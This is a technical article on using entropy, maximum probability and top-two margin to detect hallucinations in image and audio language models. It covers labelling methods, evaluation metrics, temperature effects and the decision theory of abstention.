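# Entropy, maximum probability and top-two margin as detectors of hallucination in image and audio language models

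## Hallucination, and how a detector of it is graded

Image and audio language models are neural networks that take a picture or a recording as input and produce text about it, either a caption or an answer to a question. Sometimes the text describes things that are not in the picture or recording, which researchers call hallucination. Few users will check every caption against its image, so researchers look for signals that a particular caption needs checking. Entropy, maximum probability and top-two margin are among the signals that take the least computation. They are calculated directly from the probabilities that the model computes as it produces the text.

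Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a kitchen floor next to a stove, and a model captions it "A brown dog sleeping on a kitchen floor beside a bowl". There is no bowl in the photograph. For the last word, the model gave "bowl" a probability of 0.45, "stove" 0.35, "chair" 0.15 and "door" 0.05. The maximum probability is the 0.45 for "bowl". The top-two margin is the difference between "bowl" and "stove", which is 0.10. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all four words. A low maximum probability, a small margin or a high entropy is a reason to suspect hallucination, and here all three give some reason to doubt the caption. If the model had given "bowl" a probability of 0.95, none of the three would have flagged the caption, even though it would still be wrong.

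The probabilities are computed from logits, the raw scores, positive or negative, that the last layer of the network computes for each candidate. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities considerably, because the exponential grows fast. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high probability therefore means that a candidate's logit is high relative to the others, though it may still be low in itself.

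### What counts as a hallucination

In the narrow sense, a hallucination is content in a caption or answer that the image or sound does not support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) calls this a faithfulness hallucination. It also counts contradictions of established world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, and calls these factuality hallucinations. The survey divides faithfulness errors by level: the wrong object (apples described as peaches), the wrong attribute of a correctly named object (its colour or shape), and the wrong scene or relation (left for right). All 27 image-to-text benchmarks in the survey's table test faithfulness, and only seven also test factuality.

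Sound makes the narrow definition harder to apply. Sridhar, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Audio Captioning with Faithful Guidance Using Audio-Text Shared Latent Representation*, compare the captions "Horse is trotting" and "Someone is tapping on a surface". The captions share almost no words, but the two events can sound alike, and a listener with only the recording might accept either. They argue that a measure of hallucination should penalise this confusion less than a caption that reports silence where a crowd applauds. Describing a horse in a photograph as a tapping hand would be a plain error.

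A model can answer a question wrongly without hallucinating. The kitchen photograph shows a stove but no bowl. If the model answers "yes" to "Is there a bowl in the image?", it asserts an object that is absent. If it answers "no" to "Is there a stove?", it is also wrong, but it has not invented anything. A study that compares each answer with a reference answer will usually count both as errors, so a detector graded on those labels is strictly a detector of wrong answers.

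### How studies label captions and answers

The best-known method for labelling hallucinations in captions uses a fixed list of objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It was built on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that annotators captioned and in which they outlined objects of 80 kinds. CHAIR splits a generated caption into words, makes plurals singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. A separate rule keeps the "dog" in "hot dog" from counting as a dog. CHAIR counts an object as hallucinated if the caption mentions it but its kind appears in neither the outlines nor the human captions.

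Rohrbach and colleagues needed both the annotators' object outlines and the human-written captions because each source misses objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables in captions, and caption writers leave out much of what is in view. With only one source, CHAIR overestimated hallucination.

The method yields a per-instance rate, which is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and a per-sentence rate, which is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, and only the bench is absent, its per-instance rate is 0.33 and its per-sentence rate is 1. *MetaToken* (2024) keeps the label for each object, 0 for present and 1 for hallucinated. A word-by-word detector needs these per-object labels.

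*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), where a model has many more chances to name something absent than in a caption of nine or ten words. CHAIR's main limit, which *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) mentions, is that someone must fix the list of categories beforehand. CHAIR would catch the error in the kitchen caption because "bowl" is on the MSCOCO list, but it would record nothing if the caption had called the brown dog black.

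Human annotators can judge such cases, but the work is laborious. Li, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, had the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7b describe 500 MSCOCO images, and annotators marked every sentence as hallucinated or not. They did not have the resources to record which type of error each sentence contained. Some benchmarks save labour by having another language model mark the responses, for instance on a scale from 0 to 6, but the labels then include that model's mistakes.

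An answer is usually labeled a hallucination when it doesn't match a reference answer. POPE, a common benchmark for object hallucination, takes 500 MSCOCO images and asks six questions about each, in the form "Is there a (certain object) in the image?". Three have the answer "yes" and three "no". In the benchmark's three versions, the absent objects are chosen at random, because they are frequent in the whole dataset, or because they often occur with objects that are in the image. Since the reference answers come from the MSCOCO annotations, they include the annotators' errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine every image. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. In one of the errors, a kite carried over someone's shoulder was labeled as an umbrella.

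### Two senses of reference-free

Papers often describe entropy, maximum probability and margin as reference-free, a term with two meanings. In the wider sense, a score is reference-free if computing it requires no human-written correct caption or answer, even if it requires a second model. Sridhar and colleagues use CLAP, a network that maps sounds and texts into a shared space where their closeness can be measured. They compute one CLAP score between the recording and the generated caption, which is reference-free in this wider sense, and another between the generated caption and a human-written one, which is not.

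Li and colleagues use the word more strictly, for methods that use no external tools. The CLAP score does not meet this definition in either version. The three probability scores do, as long as the probabilities come from the model that produced the caption.

In either sense, measuring how well the score detects hallucinations still requires labels. A program can compute the margin for a million unlabelled captions, but finding out whether small margins go with hallucinations requires captions with a known verdict from CHAIR, annotators or reference answers. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) make the same distinction in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, saying that uncertainty scores can be computed without ground truth but need it for calibration. Choosing a threshold also requires labels, at least if the user wants to know in advance what share of hallucinations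 it will catch.

### AUROC, and what it leaves out

A detector gives each caption a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a caption is flagged. A stricter threshold flags fewer faithful captions but misses more hallucinations. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of faithful captions wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve.

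Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret AUROC more simply, as the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated caption gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. A value below 0.5 means that faithful captions tend to get the more suspicious scores. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it.

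Suppose that 100 of 1,000 captions contain a hallucination. This 10% rate is realistic for short captions, since Rohrbach and colleagues found that 7.4% to 17.7% of them mentioned absent objects, depending on the model. Suppose also that the detector has an AUROC near 0.80. If each hallucinated caption is paired with each faithful one, the detector rates the hallucinated caption as more suspicious in about 72,000 of the 90,000 pairs. At the chosen threshold, it catches 70% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 25% of the faithful captions.

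| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Faithful | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 295 | 705 | 1,000 |

Of the 295 flagged captions, only 70 are hallucinated, so the detector's precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 24%. Someone checking the flagged captions would find nothing wrong with roughly three in four. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90 is good. That fairly describes how well the detector orders the captions, but it is a poor guide to how many false flags a checker will have to review. Plain accuracy would understate the detector's usefulness, since its verdict is right on 745 captions, while a detector that never flags anything would be right on 900.

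Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 captions were hallucinated. The same detector at the same threshold would flag 350 hallucinated captions and 125 faithful ones, for a precision of 74%. Its AUROC would still be 0.80.

Errors in the labels, however, change the AUROC. In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) graded the same set of POPE answers twice, first with the original labels and then with corrected ones that also leave out the ambiguous questions. The AUROC of their own reliability score, which combines evidence from several looks at an image, rose from 0.805 to 0.896. That of a plain confidence score from a single look rose from 0.564 to 0.654. The gap between the two scores stayed almost the same, so the comparison within the study still held. But a reader comparing 0.805 from one paper with 0.896 from another would mistake better labelling for a better detector.

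### AUPRC and its base rate

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, the share of positive items that the detector finds, over all thresholds. The area under it is AUPRC, also written AUPR or AUC-PR. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common positive items are. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of positives at every threshold, so the chance level for AUPRC is that share, called the base rate.

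In the worked example, the AUPRC depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated captions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 fits the point in the table. With hallucinated captions as the positive class, the AUPRC is then about 0.36, which is low but well above the chance level of 0.10. If faithful captions are the positive class instead, the same scores give an AUPRC of about 0.97, but the chance level is already 0.90.

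An AUPRC is nearly impossible to interpret without its positive class and base rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both. For one image classifier, the AUPRC is 43% when errors are the positive class (base rate 5%) and 100% when correct answers are the positive class (base rate 95%).

The choice of unit to label can change the base rate just as much. In the annotated descriptions of Li and colleagues, the chance level is 35.7% for sentences and 83.0% for whole passages, presumably because one hallucinated sentence is enough for a passage to count as hallucinated. An AUPRC of 80% would therefore be strong for sentences but worse than chance for passages.

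### Risk-coverage and calibration

Some users want a model to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score works for this purpose. An evaluator sorts the captions from least to most suspicious and keeps only the first part of the list. Coverage is the share of captions kept, and risk is the share of kept captions that are wrong. In the example, dropping the 295 flagged captions leaves 705, of which 30 are wrong, so coverage is 70.5% and risk is 4.3%, compared with a risk of 10% at full coverage.

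The area under this curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. A random order gives a flat curve at the overall error rate, so this measure, too, depends on the base rate of errors. When Ding and Zhang switched to the corrected POPE labels, the area for their score fell from 3.11% to 0.78%, partly because the ordering was better and partly because fewer answers counted as wrong.

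None of these measures asks whether a probability of 0.9 means what it appears to mean. Calibration does: among answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

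Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 answers, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and a second holds the other 400, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The formula applies directly to maximum probability. Entropy and margin do not estimate the chance that an answer is right, so they must be converted into such an estimate before their ECE can be calculated.

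A model's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful for detecting errors, and the reverse is also true. A model that attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every answer and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Halving every confidence ruins the calibration of a well-calibrated model but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE to address the hallucinations that entropy misses because the model gives them high probability. Over a labelled set, a high ECE can show that confident answers are wrong too often, but it cannot identify individual hallucinations such as the caption with the missing bowl.

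## How the three scores are computed

All three scores are computed in the same steps: choose a list of candidates, give each a raw score, convert the raw scores into probabilities, and reduce the probabilities to one number. Published versions differ mostly in where the candidates come from and how they combine the tokens of a sentence.

### Where the candidates come from

Some questions limit the answer to a few candidates. For "Is there a bowl in the image?" the candidates are "yes" and "no", and the raw scores are the model's logits for those two words. The candidates can also be verdicts on an answer the model has already given. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, a study of audio language models, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) asked each model whether the recording supported its own answer. They allowed only "true" or "false" and rescaled the likelihoods of the two words to sum to one. The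 rescaled likelihood of "true" is a confidence score called P(True), which differs from the maximum probability when "false" is more likely. If "true" gets 0.1 and "false" gets 0.9, the maximum probability is 0.9, which wrongly suggests confidence in the original answer, while P(True) is only 0.1.

Captions have no fixed list of alternatives, so researchers have to assemble a pool of candidates. Sarkar and Das (2025), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, took candidate answers from the dataset or generated them with a program, then computed all three scores over that set as baselines for their own detector. A separate network can supply the raw scores for such a pool. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a caption into two vectors of length one, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. CLAP does the same for a recording and a caption. The resulting probabilities come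 from CLIP or CLAP, so the captioning model may have been more or less confident than they suggest. Such scores are reference-free only in the wider sense.

With sampling, the model produces its own candidate answers. Kuan and colleagues first had the model answer at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always yields its likeliest answer, and marked that answer right or wrong. They then drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1, matched each one to an answer option, and used the counts as probabilities. If seven of the ten answers are "dog", two are "wolf" and one is "siren", the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Ten draws give only a coarse estimate. An option with a true probability of 0.05 is missing from about 60% of such samples. With four options, the ten answers can form only 23 sets of counts, ignoring which option gets which count, so many questions get the same score. The most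 frequent of the ten answers may also differ from the answer that was marked.

Counting works only if different wordings of the same answer are counted together. For open-ended answers, Kuan and colleagues used semantic entropy, which groups answers when a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. They then added the probabilities of the answers in each group.

The largest candidate set is the model's whole vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The model assigns a logit to each of them every time it generates a token. *MetaToken* computes its scores over this set when a caption names an object. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also used entropy, maximum probability and margin as baselines for object words in captions.

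### From raw scores to three numbers

Let s₁ to s_K be the raw scores of K candidates and T the temperature. The softmax gives candidate i the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Write p₍₁₎ for the largest of these probabilities and p₍₂₎ for the second largest. The scores are then

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

maximum probability = p₍₁₎

top-two margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

A candidate with zero probability adds nothing to the entropy, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and log K when all K candidates are equally probable, so dividing entropy by log K gives a normalised value between 0 and 1. Maximum probability ranges from 1/K to 1, and the top-two margin ranges from 0 to 1.

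Suppose CLIP compares the kitchen photograph with four captions and computes similarities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. These are divided by the temperature before the softmax, which gives 30, 28, 25 and 20 at a temperature of 0.01, or 6, 5.6, 5 and 4 at 0.05.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006, 0.000 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
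| 0.05 | 0.460, 0.308, 0.169, 0.062 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.261, 0.256, 0.248, 0.236 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same image and captions. Sarkar and Das give a range of 0.01 to 0.05 for their sharpening parameter, which corresponds to T here, so the top caption could get 88% or 46% within that range. A probability from a caption pool is therefore hard to interpret unless its temperature is known. A method called temperature scaling uses labelled data to choose the temperature so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy.

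The make-up of the pool matters as much. Adding a paraphrase of the best caption, also with a similarity of 0.30, splits the probability between the two wordings. At a temperature of 0.01, the maximum probability falls from 0.88 to 0.47, the margin falls from 0.76 to 0, and entropy rises from 0.40 to 0.90 nats. All three scores now indicate more uncertainty, but only about the wording. Adding up the probabilities of captions that mean the same thing, as semantic entropy does, removes this effect. A pool of four bad captions can also give one of them a high probability, because only the differences between similarities count. For example, similarities of 0.15, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.05 give exactly the probabilities in the table.

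Dividing entropy by log K doesn't change the ranking of items that all have the same number of candidates, K. *MetaToken* divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is the same for every token a model writes. The division can change the ranking when K varies. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a normalised entropy of 1, the highest possible. A question with four answers at probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 has a higher entropy, 0.79 nats, but a normalised entropy of only 0.57. In a related setting, Song and colleagues normalise the entropy of a model's attention over the kinds of object in an image, because images differ in how many kinds they contain.

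### How the scores can disagree

For example, a model might choose two captions, A and B, each from four candidates. The candidates' probabilities are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 for caption A, and 0.50, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167 for caption B.

| | Maximum probability | Entropy (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Caption B | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.33 |

Maximum probability cannot distinguish the two captions. A is safer by entropy because nearly all its probability is on two candidates, but B is safer by margin because no other candidate is nearly as probable as its top one. A detector that flags one of the two captions will therefore flag B if it uses entropy and A if it uses margin.

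This conflict follows from the formulas. Suppose the top candidate has probability m, which leaves 1 − m for the other K − 1 candidates. If they share it equally, as in caption B, the margin and the entropy both reach their largest possible values for that m. The margin is then (Km − 1)/(K − 1), and the entropy is −m log m − (1 − m) log[(1 − m)/(K − 1)]. The two scores conflict because a large margin indicates confidence and a large entropy indicates doubt.

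For a given maximum probability m, the margin is smallest when the second most likely candidate has as much probability as possible. The smallest margin is 0 when m is 0.5 or less, and 2m − 1 when m is larger. Entropy is smallest when the remaining probability is on as few candidates as possible, with none above m. When m is at least 0.5, a single candidate can have all the remaining probability.

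| Maximum probability | Margin, 4 candidates | Entropy, 4 candidates | Margin, 32,000 candidates | Entropy, 32,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.07 | 1.31 to 1.38 | 0 to 0.30 | 1.31 to 7.87 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.69 to 1.24 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.69 to 5.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 to 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.33 to 1.36 |

With four candidates and a maximum probability of 0.9, entropy and the top-two margin can vary only slightly. Over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy can vary widely even when the maximum probability is fixed, because the remaining probability may be concentrated on one other token or spread over thousands. Chow's rule, under which a system declines to answer whenever the maximum probability falls below a threshold, does not distinguish between these two cases.

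### Why two candidates leave nothing to compare

With two candidates, all three scores rank predictions in the same order of confidence. If the larger probability is p, the smaller is 1 − p, and p is at least 0.5. The maximum probability is p, and the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which rises with p. The entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its slope is log[(1 − p)/p], which is negative for every p above 0.5, so entropy falls as p rises.

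All three scores therefore rank yes/no answers in the same order from most to least suspicious. AUROC, AUPRC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on that order, so each is the same for all three scores. If a paper reports different AUROCs for entropy and maximum probability on yes/no questions, it has either normalised over more than the two answers or scored something else.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, give an example of both. On the yes/no questions of POPE, with the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, their entropy baseline has an AUROC of 0.801 and their probability baseline 0.933. They compute the entropy over the whole vocabulary, so it also depends on how the model spreads probability over words other than "yes" and "no". Their probability baseline, AvgProb, is −log p of the answer token, which need not be the most likely token because they fed some of the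 answers to the model themselves (teacher forcing).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05, and an experimenter uses teacher forcing to score both answers. The model computes these probabilities before either word appears, so both answers have the same entropy, maximum probability and margin. None of the three scores can therefore be used to identify the wrong answer. The probability of the forced word can, because it is 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no". The AUROC of 0.933 measures how well the probability of a supplied answer detects errors, so it isn't evidence for maximum probability.

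### When temperature changes the ranking

When each item has only two candidates, changing the temperature does not change how the items rank, as long as all items share the same temperature. If the gap between the two raw scores is d and the temperature is T, the larger probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), which increases with d at every temperature.

With three candidates, the scores can rank the same two photographs differently. Suppose the logits are 10, 9 and 0 for one photograph and 10, 8.5 and 8.5 for another. The first photograph has one candidate close to the top one, and the second has two that are slightly further away.

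| | Maximum probability, T = 1 | Maximum probability, T = 0.4 | Entropy, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Logits 10, 8.5, 8.5 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

At a temperature of 1, the photograph with one close rival looks safer by both scores, but at 0.4 the photograph with two moderate rivals does. The maximum probability at temperature T equals 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gap/T)), where the sum runs over the gaps between the top candidate and each of its rivals. At low temperatures, the nearest rival contributes most of the sum, while at high temperatures distant rivals contribute almost as much as near ones, so two moderate rivals together add more than a single close one.

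Changing the temperature can also reverse which photograph has the larger margin. In this example the second photograph has the larger margin at both temperatures. But if its two rivals had logits of 8.9, its margin would be smaller than the first photograph's at a temperature of 1 (0.40 against 0.46) and slightly larger at 0.2 (0.988 against 0.987).

With more than two candidates, the AUROC of each score depends partly on the temperature. A researcher who tunes a new detector but leaves the baselines at an arbitrary temperature may be comparing the detector with baselines that would perform better at another temperature.

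### Scoring words and sentences

The model computes a separate distribution for each token in a caption, and each distribution gives one token score. Scoring a word or a whole caption requires pooling its token scores into a single number.

Even a single word can need pooling. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "skateboard" into "sk", "ate" and "board", with probabilities of 0.40, 0.98 and 0.99. After "sk", the rest of the word is nearly certain. The mean of the three probabilities is 0.79, which hides the model's uncertainty about the first token, while the first token and the minimum both give 0.40. *MetaToken* uses the entropy, maximum probability and margin at the first token of an object's name. Song and colleagues average the scores of all the pieces. *Beyond the Global Scores* cuts off the finished caption just before the object word and runs the model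 again on what remains, which gives the model's state just before it named the object.

The first token is a poor choice when several plausible words begin with it. If the model assigns nearly all the probability to "sk" but then splits it between the continuations for "skateboard" and "skis", the uncertainty appears at the second token. The minimum over the word's tokens would capture it.

Averaging token probabilities over a whole caption can also hide a doubtful word. Suppose a caption has twenty tokens, nineteen with a probability of 0.95 and one, the word "bowl", with 0.20. Its mean is 0.91. A caption in which every token has 0.90 gets a lower mean and so looks more suspicious, though it contains no doubtful word. The minimum probability singles out the first caption, but longer captions have more chances to include an improbable token, and that token may reflect a harmless choice between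 "asleep" and "sleeping".

Length also distorts the probability of a complete caption, which is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although every token is equally probable. The usual remedy is to divide the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens. *MetaToken* instead divides the sum by the token position raised to an adjustable power. A power of 0 leaves the sum unchanged, and a power of 1 gives roughly the average. The sum starts at the beginning of the caption, so an object's score also reflects every word before it. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) applies this score and the rest of *MetaToken*'s list to individual tokens.

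Entropy over complete answers is harder to compute because nobody can list every answer a model might write. Kuan and colleagues estimate it by sampling answers and averaging −log p over them, where p is the probability of the whole answer. They describe two ways to correct for length. Suppose one sampled answer has two tokens and a total −log p of 2.0, and another has eight tokens and a total of 1.6. Dividing each total by its own answer's length gives 1.0 and 0.2, which average 0.6. Dividing the combined total of 3.6 by all ten tokens gives 0.36. Kuan and colleagues chose the second method because they found it more stable when answers differ in length. It also gives long answers more weight.

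Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most likely token, so the written token's probability is the maximum probability. One of *MetaToken*'s features is the log-probability of the most likely token minus that of the written token. *Beyond the Global Scores* notes that this difference is always zero under greedy decoding, and replaces it with the written token's probability.

But the decoding settings the paper lists include a temperature of 0.1, at which the written token can occasionally differ from the most likely one. In the kitchen caption, where "bowl" had a probability of 0.45 and "stove" 0.35, a temperature of 0.1 raises "bowl" to about 0.93 and lowers "stove" to about 0.07, so the model would still write "stove" in about 7% of runs. The maximum probability, margin and entropy at that point would be the same whichever word it wrote. Sampling at higher temperatures makes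 such cases common, so the written token's probability and the maximum probability become two different scores.

The names of the scores can also be confusing. *MetaToken* defines "probability margin" as 1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎, which is one minus the top-two margin, so a high value is a sign of possible hallucination. Its "variation ratio" is one minus the maximum probability. The word "max" is ambiguous too. Maximum probability here is a maximum over candidates at a single point. A score that takes the maximum of −log p over the tokens of a sentence picks out the least likely token, which is the minimum pooling described above. Two papers' "max" scores can therefore mean nearly opposite things, depending on whether the maximum is over candidates or over positions.

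### What access each score needs

The source of the candidates determines what a user must obtain from the model.

| Candidates | Needed from the captioning or answering model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Listed answers | The log-probability of each answer | Little for one-word answers; longer ones need scoring one by one |
| Caption pool ranked by CLIP or CLAP | Only the finished caption, if it is to join the pool | One run of CLIP or CLAP over the pool |
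| Sampled answers, counted | Only text | One further answer per sample |
| Whole vocabulary at one token | Top log-probability for maximum probability, top two for margin, all of them for entropy | Almost none |

Models with public weights meet all of these requirements, and *MetaToken* describes its method as applicable to any open-source model. For hosted commercial models, access to log-probabilities depends on the provider and the model, so a user has to check the current documentation. If the interface returns only text, counting sampled answers still works but requires repeated requests.

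Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20. The maximum probability and the margin are then exact, but the entropy is not. If those 20 tokens hold 98% of the probability in a vocabulary of 32,000, the missing 2% could add at most 0.29 nats, which would happen if it were spread evenly over the remaining tokens. That uncertainty is large when the top 20 tokens contribute only 0.3 nats to the entropy, but small when they contribute 2 nats. Rescaling the 20 probabilities to sum to one gives the entropy over those tokens alone, rather than over the full vocabulary.

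## What theory says the scores can and cannot detect

The clearest case for maximum probability comes from Chow's rule, which tells a system when to answer and when to abstain. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and weighted errors, rejections and correct readings separately. Chow (1970) related the error rate to the share of characters the machine rejects. The same reasoning applies to a model that can answer a question about an image or decline.

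Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. Suppose also that the model's probabilities are the true posterior, meaning that each candidate's probability is its actual chance of being right given the image. The top candidate then has an expected cost of 1 − p₍₁₎, and no other candidate has a lower one. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p₍₁₎ > c, which is the same as

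p₍₁₎ < 1 − c

If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the model should answer only when its top probability is at least 0.8. In the kitchen caption, "bowl" had a probability of 0.45, so writing it has an expected loss of 0.55 and the model should abstain. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when c is 0.2 it makes no difference whether a probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. The most probable of four candidates always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a model choosing among four never abstains if the loss for abstaining is more than 0.75.

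Many users cannot assign a numerical loss to abstaining. They might instead set a maximum error rate among the answers given, or a minimum share of questions the model must answer. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that all three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution, which is to rank the inputs by the expected loss from answering and answer those with the lowest loss, with only the cut-off differing between versions. Their proof also covers a system that does not pick the best answer, provided the ranking uses the expected loss of the answer it did pick. If a captioning model samples "stove" with probability 0.35 instead of "bowl" with probability 0.45, the right score is therefore 0.35.

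### Why maximum probability ranks best when the probabilities are right

Suppose a user keeps 700 of 1,000 answers. If one of the kept answers has a 30% chance of being wrong and one of the dropped answers has a 10% chance, swapping them lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2. Such swaps can lower it further until every kept answer has a top probability at least as high as that of every dropped one. The same holds for any number of kept answers, so no other score computed from the same true posterior can have a better expected risk-coverage curve or a higher expected AUROC.

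Entropy and margin can match this ranking, as they do with two candidates, but cannot beat it. Captions A and B from the previous section both had a top probability of 0.50, so both are wrong half the time. Entropy flags B and margin flags A, but neither choice improves detection. If B's top probability rises to 0.52 and its three other candidates have 0.16 each, B becomes the safer caption, but entropy still flags it because its entropy is 1.22 nats, against 0.79 for A.

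With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the mistakes can be much larger.

| Distribution | Chance of error | Entropy (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, the rest spread evenly | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.30, the rest spread evenly | 0.70 | 7.87 | 0.30 |

Entropy can rank an answer with a 10% chance of error as more suspicious than one with a 50% chance, and margin can rank an answer with a 36% chance of error as slightly more suspicious than one with a 70% chance.

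Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that under a true posterior, the chance of error is at most half the entropy in bits, for any number of candidates. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) The bound is exact for the coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit and an error chance of 0.5. It is loose for the first distribution in the table, where an entropy of 1.97 bits gives a bound of 0.98, almost ten times the actual chance of error. Low entropy therefore guarantees a low chance of error, but the chance of error can also be low when entropy is high.

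Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how often Chow's rule abstains, which can be used to check a model's probabilities. If those probabilities are the true posteriors, every answer rejected at a threshold of 0.75 has more than a 0.25 chance of being wrong. A model that is wrong on 10% of all images can then reject at most 40% of them, since 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. If its top probability is below 0.75 on half of the images, its probabilities cannot be the true posteriors.

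The optimality of maximum probability also depends on all errors carrying the same penalty. Sridhar and colleagues wanted a smaller penalty for confusing a trotting horse with tapping than for reporting silence during applause. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for the first confusion and 1 for the second. A recording with even odds between horse and tapping then has an expected penalty of 0.1, while one with probabilities of 0.8 for applause and 0.2 for silence has an expected penalty of 0.2. Maximum probability flags the first recording, although answering on the second has twice the expected penalty.

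Entropy is the right score under log loss, where the penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the true candidate. This loss scores the whole distribution and not just the top answer. Its expected value is the entropy of the true posterior plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) rewrites the optimal reject rule in terms of this divergence, with a threshold that varies from input to input. When the model's probabilities are right, the divergence is zero and the rule reduces to a threshold on entropy. For hallucination, however, a loss based on whether the answer is wrong is more natural than log loss, because a user who reads a caption sees one wording and not a distribution.

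### Where margin and entropy came from

Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, where it measures the average information needed to encode an outcome. Four equally likely captions have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes/no questions identify the one that occurred. Entropy depends on the probability of every candidate, including the unlikely ones, so the tail of the distribution affects it strongly.

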